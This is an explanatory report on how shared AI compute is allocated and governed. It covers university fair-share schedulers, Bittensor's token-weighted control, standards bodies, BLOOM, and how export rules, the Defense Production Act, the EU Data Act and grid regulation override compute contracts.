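Universities often pool money to buy one large cluster instead of many small ones. Columbia University's Insomnia cluster began in February 2024 as a joint purchase by 21 research groups and departments, according to the university's *High Performance Computing*. By spring 2026 it had 158 GPUs and about 700 user accounts.

Most such clusters use fair-share scheduling. Each group has a share of the machine, and the software that runs the queue favours groups that have recently used less than theirs. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the formula for Slurm, a widely used queueing program:

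priority factor = 2^(−usage ÷ share)

Usage is the group's part of all the computing done on the cluster. A group that has used nothing gets a factor of 1. A group with a 25 per cent share gets 0.71 if it has used 12.5 per cent, 0.5 if it has used 25 per cent, and 0.25 if it has used 50 per cent.

Slurm gives recent use more weight than old use. Each site chooses a half-life, the time after which past use counts half as much. Suppose the group that used 50 per cent stops running jobs while others keep the cluster equally busy. After one half-life, its recorded usage is 25 per cent and its factor is back to 0.5. After two, its factor is 0.71. A group can therefore run a large experiment before a deadline and make up for it by waiting. The formula sets no limit on use, so even a group with a very low factor can run jobs when nobody else wants the chips.

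Heavy use by colleagues can also lower a researcher's priority. In SchedMD's worked example, a user entitled to 5 per cent of the machine has never run a job. Because others in the same group have used far more than their shares, the formula treats this user as having used 15 per cent and gives a fair-share factor of 0.125. Since release 19.05, Slurm has by default used a different method, which ranks the groups first and then puts every member of a higher-ranked group ahead of every member of a lower-ranked one.

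The fair-share factor is usually one of several that decide a job's place in the queue. The New York consortium Empire AI has a cluster called Alpha, with 192 H100s and H200s for ten member institutions. Arias lists the weights in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model*: up to 50,000 points for fair share, 10,000 for time spent waiting and 5,000 for the size of the job. Each member is allocated 10 per cent of the cluster. Under the classic formula, a member that had used 5 per cent would get about 35,400 points for fair share, and one that had used 20 per cent would get 12,500. Waiting time and job size together can add at most 15,000 points, which is less than the gap of 22,900, so the heavier user could not overtake the lighter one by waiting.

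Alpha also bars any institution from using more than 96 GPUs at once, however many are free. A limit of 10 per cent would have left each member with 19 GPUs, too few for large training runs, while no limit would have let one member fill the cluster for days. The consortium reached this arrangement through trial and error. It used to give members priority weeks on part of the cluster, and it halved the number of machines set aside for those weeks because most jobs needed only one. In *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption*, Harrison announced that fair share would replace the priority weeks from September 2025.

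### Who sets the shares?

Fair-share software applies whatever shares someone has given it. At Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, a cluster committee sets them. The Kempner Institute (2024) divided its cluster for the 2024–25 academic year as follows:

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Directors, institute investigators and associate faculty who had paid towards the cluster | 70% |
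| Graduate students | 12% |
| Research fellows | 11% |
| Associate faculty who had not paid | 6% |
| Undergraduate programmes | 1% |

Professors there could raise their share by contributing at least $300,000 to that year's equipment purchase. A professor who paid 5 per cent of the cost of 144 GPUs would get extra priority equivalent to about seven GPUs. The payment bought a larger share but no right to jump the queue, and professors who left Harvard got nothing back. The arrangement follows Ostrom's second principle, since those who contribute more may use more, but it also favours researchers with large budgets.

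Columbia gives its researchers more of a voice. A committee chaired by a professor oversees the clusters, and interested faculty can join operations meetings every two weeks. In April 2026 members discussed whether to discount hours in a queue where other jobs can interrupt the work. According to Columbia University's *Shared Research Computing Policy Advisory Committee (SRCPAC) Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026), a 99 per cent discount would make a 100-hour job count as one hour against the group's share. This would give researchers a reason to use chips that would otherwise sit idle, although there were few of these, because average use of the Insomnia cluster was 91 per cent between July 2025 and March 2026. Thirty-seven people attended the meeting, several of them staff. Students and postdoctoral researchers probably make up most of the users, but professors largely control the rules, and groups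 that bought machines keep priority.

Technical settings can matter as much as the shares. Until July 2026, Michigan State University's computing centre, ICER, counted an hour on any GPU as the same amount of use. ICER's *Tuning FairShare Priority Calculation* (2026) explains that an hour on a V100, a chip from 2017, now counts as half an hour on an H200. The H200's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about eight times the V100's, so H200 users still get roughly four times as much arithmetic for the same loss of priority. ICER also found that its old settings had pushed moderate users' priority to zero, so they ranked no higher than the heaviest users. A user now has to run 40 GPUs for about two days before their priority reaches zero.

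### Punishing abuse

Clusters need penalties because users can get round the formula. On Alpha, someone might try to make a job look small by requesting a GPU without any ordinary processor cores, so Empire AI reserves 12 cores with every GPU and counts them as use. At Harvard, a student who runs jobs for someone without access to the Kempner cluster loses their own access.

The University of Utah follows Ostrom's fifth principle closely on its login nodes, the shared computers where users prepare their jobs. A program called Arbiter tracks how much processor time and memory each person uses. Under CHPC's *2.1 General HPC Cluster Policies*, about 15 minutes of excessive use leads Arbiter to cut the user's limits to 80 per cent of normal for half an hour. If the user carries on, it cuts them to 50 per cent for an hour and then to 30 per cent for two hours. The user gets an email with a graph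 of their usage, and their recorded penalty level drops by one for every three hours of good conduct. Virginia Tech's penalties are harsher. Its staff may kill a job without warning, and under ARC's *Acceptable Use Policy* repeated abuse can lead to a formal warning, suspension and permanent loss of access.

Garrido-Merchán rates graduated penalties as one of the least developed parts of commons-governed AI. That survey covers ten types of institution but leaves out university clusters, where such penalties are routine. However, staff rather than fellow users impose the penalties on these clusters, and appeals are weak. The Kempner committee's decisions on requests to reserve large numbers of GPUs are final.

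### Do tokens give users a vote?

Decentralised compute networks connect machines that belong to many owners and pay those owners in cryptocurrency. Supporters often present them as a way to escape control by a few large companies. Bittensor is the largest example in AI. Its token, TAO, had a total market value of $3.4 billion in March 2026.

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as generating text, running models for users or predicting how proteins fold. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 subnets in March, each with up to 256 participants. Miners do the work, and validators score it. Of the new tokens a subnet receives, 41 per cent go to the miners, 41 per cent to the validators and 18 per cent to the subnet's owner, who defines the task.

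The software combines the validators' scores according to their stake, the amount of TAO that they and their backers have locked up. Suppose three validators hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a subnet's stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The stake-weighted median is 0.2, so the software cuts the two higher scores to 0.2. This protects miners from a small group of dishonest validators, but it lets anyone with more than half the stake decide what counts as good work.

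Token holders also influence which AI work the network pays for. Since an upgrade in February 2025, a subnet's income has depended largely on how much TAO they stake in it.

Bittensor's users and engineers have no vote on the network's rules. Bittensor's *Governance* states, "There is no on-chain voting today." An earlier senate of large stakeholders no longer exists. Any two of three key holders can change the software. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* identifies all three as employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which has not published their names. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, at most 32 large stakeholders and subnet owners could block the key holders' decisions, but the plan had not taken effect by August 2026. Jacob Steeves, a co-founder, has set a target of around December 2027 for full decentralisation.

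Token-weighted voting might not spread power widely. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed almost two years of records from 64 subnets, up to the day before the February 2025 upgrade. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could together form a majority. Older and larger subnets were less concentrated.

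These percentages probably overstate the problem. Some subnets had more than 10,000 wallets in the data, but a subnet now has room for only 256 participants at a time, so most of those wallets must have belonged to participants who had left. One per cent of 10,000 wallets is 100, which could be a large part of the active membership. Wallets also don't correspond to individual people, since one person can own several and a validator's stake can come from many backers. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI.

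A more damaging finding is that, at least until 2025, Bittensor rewarded miners more reliably for owning tokens than for useful computing. Miners are supposed to earn more for better work, but the correlation between their scores and their rewards was only 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between their stake and their rewards was 0.5 to 0.8. Validators with more stake also earned more, but Bittensor intends that.

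In 2026, Covenant AI, which ran some of Bittensor's most prominent subnets, announced that it was leaving the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* reports that Dare accused Steeves of suspending rewards to Covenant's subnets and selling large amounts of TAO to put pressure on the company. The published control structure supports Dare's general complaint that a few people can change the rules, but it does not establish that Steeves directed those people. There was no vote and no independent body to hear an appeal, so Covenant's main remedy was to leave.

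Covenant had done substantial AI work on the network. According to the crypto exchange MEXC, it describes its language model Covenant-72B as the largest anyone has trained from scratch in a decentralised way. Training a model with 72 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about seven times as much as Prime Intellect's run in 2024, but less than half a per cent of the American threshold of 10²⁶.

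Akash, another decentralised network, was designed to rent out computing capacity directly. A customer posts what it needs and the most it will pay, machine owners bid, and the customer picks a bid, which creates a lease. People who stake Akash's token can vote on changes to the network in proportion to their holdings. Renting capacity does not give customers a vote, so an investor who never uses the network may have far more say over it than a researcher who rents chips but holds no tokens.

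### Technical standards

Engineers also write technical standards for measuring compute or connecting the machines that supply it, but these standards don't allocate compute. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, runs the MLPerf benchmarks. Its training tests measure how long each competitor takes to train the same model to the same level of accuracy. The results can differ greatly from what a chip's peak speed suggests. For example, a cluster with twice the peak speed of another trains the model only a third faster if it reaches 30 per cent of its peak and the other reaches 45 per cent. TPP, the measure in US export rules, doesn't reflect how much of its peak speed a cluster reaches, because it depends on peak speed alone.

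The Open Compute Project began in 2011, when Facebook published the designs of its servers and a data centre. Its members now write shared specifications for racks, power supplies, cooling and the modules that hold accelerators. These make it easier to fill a building with machines from different manufacturers, which is useful to a company like Anthropic, which has begun to commit to buildings before it chooses the chips. In 2023 the project also published common formats for the low-precision numbers that newer chips use, which AMD, Intel, Nvidia and four other companies had agreed on.

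Nobody has to follow these standards until a contract, a tender or a law adopts them. If a university asks bidders for a new cluster to state their MLPerf times and writes the winner's figure into the contract, the supplier may be in breach if it misses it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission consider benchmarks when it decides whether a model has systemic risk, but the Act does not name any. BIS wrote its own measure of chip performance instead of borrowing one from industry.

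Standards bodies do well on monitoring, because competitors check one another's MLPerf results before publication and have a strong incentive to find mistakes. MLCommons can reject a result or restrict a company's use of the MLPerf name. But the companies that take the tests also help to write them, and smaller buyers who rely on the results seldom have the staff to help. Garrido-Merchán sees a similar imbalance in shared benchmarks and software generally, where large companies benefit most and nobody can make them pay for the upkeep.

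### BLOOM: deciding how to use someone else's machine

BigScience, an open research collaboration, went further than any of these groups in deciding how to use a large block of compute. In 2022 it trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. French public bodies granted the computing time, worth around €3 million. The final training run used 384 Nvidia A100s for nearly four months, or about 1.1 million GPU-hours. Training on 366 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the estimate for Covenant-72B.

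More than a thousand researchers joined working groups that chose the model's design, training data and release terms. Their method of choosing languages illustrates Ostrom's second principle. The project began with eight widely spoken languages, and any group of three or more fluent speakers could add another if they agreed to select the sources and guide the processing of the text. People who wanted a share of the training run for their language therefore had to do some of the work. BLOOM eventually covered 46 human languages.

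The participants also studied BLOOM's emissions, which they estimated at 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the electricity used in the final training run, and 50.5 tonnes when they included making the equipment and running the data centre. They released the model under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses, although Garrido-Merchán considers enforcing such licences an open problem.

The participants in BigScience were not equals. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started the project and employed many of the engineers who kept the training going. Participants could decide which languages to include, but they could not give themselves more computing time. When the grant ran out, they had to persuade the French authorities or another owner of computers to provide more.

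The table compares these cases with Ostrom's principles. Its column on clusters draws on the university examples above, which differ from one another.

| Principle | Shared cluster | Bittensor | Standards bodies | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Yes, through user accounts | Limited places in each subnet | Yes for members, but anyone may use the standards | A fixed grant, with open membership |
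| Use matches contribution | Often, as buyers get larger shares | Weakly, as pay followed stake more than quality | Weakly, as others can use the work for free | Yes, in the choice of languages |
| Users can change the rules | Mainly professors | No | Members can | Yes, within the grant |
| Monitoring | Software records every job | Validators, weighted by stake | Competitors check results | Published records |
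| Graduated penalties | Yes, imposed by staff | Lower scores bring lower pay | Rejection of results | Few |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Help desks and committees | None independent of the key holders | Working groups | Working groups |
| Right to organise | If the university agrees | Yes, but key holders control the software | Yes, within competition law | While the grant lasted |
| Nested groups | Users, research groups, universities | Subnets within the network | Working groups within a consortium | Working groups within the project |

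### Does a community need to own the chips?

Garrido-Merchán argues that public compute programmes fall short of self-government because officials decide who is eligible and how much they get. In ACCESS, for example, a user group, reviewers and the machines' operators all advise on policy, but the NSF has final approval. Europe's EuroHPC does better on Ostrom's eighth principle, since national centres operate within a European body, but its users don't control the rules either. Governments may therefore relieve the shortage of compute without changing who decides how it is allocated.

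One objection is that self-government matters little when no community owns enough compute to train a leading model. Even if Empire AI's ten members used all 192 of Alpha's GPUs for a single training run, they would need about 42 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed. Communities can also combine machines without moving them to one place. In federated learning, several hospitals can train a shared model while each keeps its patients' data and does its share of the computing on site. This helps more with privacy than with the shortage of chips, because the members still have only the chips they started with.

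The reply holds for frontier training but not for public programmes. BigScience decided how to use its computing hours without owning the machine, and Ostrom's principles require outside authorities to respect a group's right to organise, not to hand over the property. The NSF could keep ownership and let elected users set the shares, the penalties and the rules on unused time. Empire AI already partly follows this model. New York State launched it, and its member universities share the cluster on equal terms, though institutions rather than individual researchers hold the shares.

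A better argument for leaving the last word with officials is that current users are not the only people affected. Taxpayers pay for the machines, and newcomers want access to them. If users of the NSF's machines elected a committee, the most research-intensive universities would dominate it, since most users work there, and could vote for rules that suited large, established groups. A sensible division would let users decide how to run the queue and punish abuse, which they understand best, while a public body decided who may join and reserved some capacity for newcomers.

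None of this would carry over easily to frontier compute, whose owners are companies with plenty of customers and no duty to share. A community that could afford to rent SpaceX's block of H200s could divide the hours by any rule its members chose, but under SpaceX's usual terms, it could still lose the chips on 90 days' notice.

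## What happens when a contract, a law and a community rule conflict?

Researchers who rent a cluster together can divide its hours as they like, but their rules bind only themselves. The owner's lease may forbid a use that the group has approved, and neither the group nor the owner can agree to something illegal. Mandatory law, meaning the rules that parties cannot agree to set aside, therefore usually comes first, followed by contract and then community rules. Much of contract law is not mandatory and only fills gaps in a contract, so the contract prevails over it.

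A community rule gains legal force when a contract or a law adopts it, as when a buyer writes an MLPerf result into a purchase contract or someone accepts BLOOM's licence. A contract or a law can also limit what a community rule allows. A university committee may promise a research group a tenth of a cluster, but if the government pays for the cluster and excludes people on its export lists, the group cannot give hours to a colleague on one of those lists.

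Legal precedence may not change what happens in practice. If a court ordered Bittensor to stop paying one of its miners, the software would keep paying that miner until the validators marked the miner down or two of the three key holders changed the code.

### Clauses for when the law changes

Long compute contracts usually include clauses to deal with new laws. An illegality clause lets a party suspend or end a duty that has become unlawful. A change-of-law clause covers duties that are still lawful but cost more to perform. If a new rule forced a data centre to spend $2 million a year on checking its customers, this clause would determine whether the operator could add that sum to the rent. Without such a clause, the operator would normally have to pay it.

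A force majeure clause excuses a party that cannot perform because of an event outside its control, such as a flood, a war or, in many contracts, an act of government. The party usually has to give prompt notice and do what it can to limit the damage. Higher costs alone seldom excuse a party, and the clause often doesn't excuse payment. If the event lasts for several months, either side can typically end the contract.

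If a contract has no suitable clause, courts apply general doctrines. English and Malaysian courts can treat a contract as ended by frustration if performance becomes impossible or unlawful, and American courts reach similar results under other names. Courts are less willing to do this when the parties could have foreseen the problem. This could matter for leases signed after January 2026, because the US House of Representatives passed its bill on remote access to chips that month.

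### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre with 6,000 H100s. It has leased 2,000 of them to the local subsidiary of a Shanghai developer until 17 February 2029, at $2.35 per chip-hour, or about $41 million a year. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could rent capacity in Southeast Asia before the November 2026 export rule. The lease was therefore probably lawful when the parties signed it. But the rule requires a licence above an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, and the tenant's chips have 31.6 million.

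The operator has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. The National Law Review reports that none of the standing exceptions in US export law applies to this control unless BIS provides otherwise.

The operator might have to cut the tenant off before learning whether it needed to. BIS and the other departments that review an application normally have up to 90 days to decide it or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions. An application filed on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, would reach that limit on 17 February. One filed on 5 December would reach it on 5 March, more than two weeks too late.

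BIS has promised to judge each case individually, but this tenant's chances of getting a licence look poor. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, and the lease fits that description. BIS might still grant a licence with conditions, such as regular reports on what the tenant runs.

If BIS intends to refuse, it must explain why and give the applicant 20 days to respond. After a refusal, the operator has 45 days to appeal to a senior Commerce Department official, but an appeal does not entitle it to keep serving the tenant in the meantime. American courts can do little to help, because Congress has exempted most export licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review.

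After a refusal, the operator could still let the tenant keep 750 H100s, which come to just under 12 million TPP, and find other customers for the remaining 1,250. This works only if the lease allows a partial reduction and no other restricted company's use counts towards the same limit.

The operator would be in more trouble if its building held only 3,000 H100s, because the tenant would then use two-thirds of them. BIS says an older control already required a licence for a main remote user like this one, and the 90-day window would not excuse past breaches. Katten advises companies in this position to speak to a lawyer before reporting themselves.

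### Who bears the loss?

Suppose BIS refuses the licence and the operator stops serving the tenant entirely. The lease has about 35 million chip-hours left. The operator finds new customers for all 2,000 chips, but it takes three months and the new rent is only $2.00:

lost rent = (35 million × $2.35) − (30.6 million × $2.00) ≈ $21 million

If the tenant kept 750 chips, the loss would fall to about $13 million. Who bears it depends mostly on what the lease provides.

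| Term in the lease | Operator's $21 million loss | Tenant's position |
|---|---|---|
| Either side may end the lease if foreign export law forbids it | The operator bears it | Loses the chips, owes no more rent and may recover rent paid in advance |
| The tenant must cover losses caused by its ownership | The tenant owes it | Loses the chips and pays compensation |
| The operator must obtain every licence the service needs | The operator bears it | Can claim the extra cost of replacement chips |
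| No relevant term | Depends on how the court treats the American rule | Either released from the lease or entitled to damages |

The lease with no relevant term is the hardest case, because the American rule is not Malaysian law. Malaysia's Contracts Act 1950 makes a contract void once performance becomes unlawful, which would release both sides. But a Malaysian court might find that the operator could still lawfully run the chips in Malaysia and had obeyed the American rule to protect its future supply. The operator would then lose the rent and also owe the tenant damages. A lease avoids most of this dispute if it names American export law or assigns the risk of a refused licence to one side.

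A tenant that is a local subsidiary may own too little to keep its promise to pay, so a careful operator would want a guarantee from the parent in Shanghai. Enforcing that guarantee in China could be difficult. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. An operator with assets or customers in China might therefore be sued for obeying the American rule.

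The operator's lender may act before any court does. Katten recommends that lenders treat export-control problems as events of default. If this operator's loan contained such a term, a refused licence could let the bank demand repayment just as the rent stopped.

Despite these complications, most operators will probably do what BIS wants. Breaking the lease would cost this operator a few tens of millions of dollars at most, while serving the tenant without a licence could cut it off from new chips. It will also need BIS's goodwill to expand, because new chips for a Malaysian company require a licence.

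### How the US government can jump the queue

The export rule can stop a supplier from serving a customer, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government make a supplier serve it first. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise federal contracts for materials and services needed for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). "National defence" has a broad meaning in the Act. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists past uses that include hurricane relief in Puerto Rico and making companies keep supplying gas and electricity to Californian utilities during an energy crisis.

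The government does this through priority-rated orders. Most are rated DO, and the most urgent are rated DX. A supplier must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before ordinary ones. It has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It may reject an order for something it does not sell. If it cannot fill an order by the requested date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may not reject an order because it has already promised the goods to a commercial customer. The supplier passes the rating on to its own American suppliers, and may not charge the government more than for a comparable ordinary order.

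Suppose a cloud company expects 10,000 GPUs in March and has promised them all to an AI developer. The Pentagon then places a DO order for the use of 4,000 of them from the end of that month. The cloud company must supply the Pentagon, so the developer gets only 6,000 until more chips arrive. Section 707 of the Act protects the cloud company from damages for delays caused by obeying the order. The developer therefore bears the loss, although it could probably still use any right it has to end the contract over late delivery.

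This protection can extend beyond formal government orders. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered about 90 airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because it put military work first. A jury awarded Eastern around $25 million, but in 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict. It held that the Act also protected a supplier that had followed the government's informal requests for priority.

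Under the Act, the government must pay for the chips it orders and cannot just take them. The Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A rated order would also be of limited use against a worldwide shortage. It could make Nvidia send finished chips to the Pentagon instead of a cloud company, but it could not make TSMC's factories in Taiwan produce more.

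#### An Act that may lapse on 11 December

The Act's main powers are temporary, and Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950. A spending bill moved their expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), and President Trump signed it on 2 September (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Government funding also runs out on 11 December. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short-term funding law as one of the likely outcomes, and Congress could use that law to extend the Act again.

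The powers have lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, though the law firm Haynes Boone thought they could arguably still place rated orders under certain contracts that already had a rating. Section 707 never expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so a supplier that had delayed a customer because of an earlier rated order would keep its protection.

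#### Threats against Anthropic and Nvidia

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the Act to make companies share safety test results with the government. It did not give the government any compute. The Trump administration has threatened, or reportedly considered, much more forceful uses of the Act.

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow unrestricted military use of Claude. Officials warned that they could invoke the Act if it refused, which might have meant forcing the company to remove safety limits from its model or restrictions from its contract. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the Act had never been used to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe. A court would have had to decide whether the power to give government orders priority also covers changing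 the product. The question did not arise because, when Anthropic refused, Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology.

The Nvidia case is closer to the Act's usual purpose, but the facts are disputed. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that Defense Secretary Hegseth and other officials discussed using the Act as leverage to get Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive in November. One official told the Post that the law could force Nvidia to move more of its production to military projects, which would have cut its profits. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened".

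Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* reports that, according to someone familiar with the board's thinking, the board did not see the talks as a threat. It also cites Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who argued that the Act does not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts and that export controls would be more effective. A rated order has to serve national defence, so one placed to punish a board could be challenged in court. But Nvidia would have had to comply while the courts considered the challenge, so even a legally weak threat could influence a company whose chips are all already committed to customers.

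### When the law rewrites a cloud contract

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to let customers in the EU switch to another provider or to their own machines, whatever the contract says. The contract can require at most two months' notice. The old provider then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. A customer that gave notice on 1 February 2027 could normally finish moving by 1 May.

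From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge customers for switching, and this includes fees for transferring data out. Until then, they can charge only what the move costs them. At 5 cents per gigabyte, a developer would pay $100,000 to move two petabytes of training data, so the ban removes a real obstacle.

The EU Data Act does not remove the minimum spend in a cloud contract, which can be a major obstacle to leaving. Suppose a French startup has promised a cloud company €12 million over three years and wants to leave after spending €4 million. The Act lets it leave with two months' notice, but does not count an early termination penalty as a switching charge, so the contract can still impose one. The Act also forbids providers from obstructing switching, so a penalty of the full remaining €8 million might not survive a legal challenge, but a smaller one probably would.

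The largest compute contracts may fall outside the Act entirely. It covers computing services that customers draw on demand from a shared pool, and an ordinary cloud account fits that description much better than a five-year lease on particular machines. A service built mainly for one customer is exempt from the ban on charges. Anthropic could not use the Act to get out of its $110 billion minimum with Amazon, because it is an American company buying from American suppliers.

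#### Competition authorities

Competition law can go further than the Data Act, because an agreement that breaks the EU's ban on anti-competitive deals is automatically void. Authorities have closely studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers but have mostly not intervened.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the investors had received rights to a share of revenue, a say in some decisions and a degree of exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that this could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for rivals to get compute. They neither accused anyone of breaking the law nor ordered any changes.

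Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the same partnerships amounted to mergers. Between September 2024 and March 2025 it decided that it had no power to review any of the three. It found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic, and that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control. The European Commission had also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. These tests mainly concern who can direct a company's policy. A supplier can therefore provide a developer's compute, own part of the developer and sell a rival model without triggering a merger review, if its shares and contracts give it little say over how the developer is run.

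The authorities have been more critical of the cloud market as a whole. In July 2025 the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year. It recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for both companies. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to regulate their clouds under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant digital platforms.

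Commercial pressure has so far changed these contracts faster than regulators have. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's computing in January 2025, when OpenAI needed more capacity than one supplier could provide. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity until that October, when it gave up the right in a deal that committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

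### When the grid cuts the power

A compute contract depends on the data centre having electricity, which a grid regulator can delay or interrupt. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 of 2025 covers sites that draw at least 75 megawatts, enough for roughly 36,000 GB300 chips. Covered sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets grid operators cut their power in an emergency. Operators can also tell some sites to switch to their own backup generators.

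If this leaves a data centre without power for 12 hours in a 30-day month, its uptime falls to 98.3 per cent, well below the 99.9 per cent that the lease may guarantee. If the force majeure clause covers orders from the grid, the tenant gets no credit and may even owe rent for the lost hours. If the clause does not cover them, the operator pays for an outage it could not legally prevent. An operator with its own generators has a weaker excuse, because it could have kept the chips running.

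The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates much of the rest of the country's grid. In December 2025 it ordered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, to create new kinds of service for large users beside power plants. Some of these let a data centre connect sooner if it accepts that PJM may interrupt its supply. FERC issued further orders on large users in June 2026. A developer that needs chips for a long training run has reason to check what kind of connection its landlord has, because the delivery date may depend on accepting a less reliable supply.

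### The government as a customer

A government can also impose terms without passing a law, by refusing to buy from companies that reject them. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for every lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted a guarantee that it would not be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic would not drop this demand, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026).

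In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing contracts for federal agencies, proposed making the Pentagon's position a standard clause. Suppliers would have to license their AI systems for any lawful government purpose, and the systems could not refuse government work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. In government contracts, the clause would override the acceptable-use rules in a supplier's standard terms. A company that objects could decline to sell to the government, unless it received a valid rated order. But a cloud company that sells other developers' models to federal agencies would have to obtain the same rights from those developers, so the clause could also affect companies that have never dealt directly with the government.

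## Who can change the rules, and how quickly?

An amendment power is the right to change a rule, subject to any required procedure and consents. For rules on compute allocation, the procedure can be as short as posting a notice on a website or as long as passing a law through two legislative chambers.

| Rule | Who may propose a change | Whose consent it needs | How long it takes | Who gets a say |
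|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated contract | Either party | Both parties | As long as the talks last | The two parties |
| Standard terms | The supplier | The supplier's alone | No notice for some changes, months for others | Customers, if they complain or leave |
| US export rule | BIS or the White House | Other departments may have to agree, but nobody votes | Can apply within days of release | The public, usually afterwards |
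| Compute threshold in the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Parliament and Council must not object | Up to six months after the Commission adopts it | National experts and usually the public, beforehand |
| Duties and deadlines in the AI Act | The European Commission | Parliament and Council | About eight months for the 2026 amendments | Elected members, governments and lobbyists |
| Access policy of ACCESS | The NSF and its advisers | The NSF | No fixed period | Advisory groups |
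| MLPerf benchmark | Members of MLCommons | The members' working group | Usually until a later test round | Members |
| Akash network | Token holders who put down a deposit | A majority of votes, weighted by stake | Days of voting | Token holders |

### How SpaceX and Anthropic rewrote their deal

Two companies can rewrite a contract whenever both agree, and SpaceX and Anthropic did so several times in 2026. When Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May, it didn't give the price, length or exit terms. SpaceX disclosed them two weeks later in its share prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the total.

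| Source of the terms | Monthly rent at full capacity | Total | First date for giving notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | About August 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft prospectus, September | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion | Not reported |
| Anthropic's public filing, 26 October | About $3.1 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | January and March 2027 |

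Even the original terms were unclear. On 28 May, according to CNA, Musk described a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice "thereafter". Read literally, that would have bound both companies for about nine months. SpaceX's final prospectus described an initial period of three months followed by 90 days' notice, a total of about six months. Musk may have included the notice period in the 180 days.

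Both companies appear to have gained from the amendments. Anthropic presumably got more capacity, since its monthly rent is now two and a half times as high. SpaceX got a customer that must stay until at least April 2027, when under the June terms it could have left by early November 2026. Anthropic's firm commitment grew roughly in line with the headline total, from at most six months' rent, or $7.5 billion, in June to up to $22 billion from December onwards under the current terms.

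The deal's end date may have changed too. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's payments would reach the $120.5 billion ceiling between late July and early December 2029. Either the companies have extended the deal beyond May 2029, or the ceiling includes billions that they do not expect Anthropic to spend.

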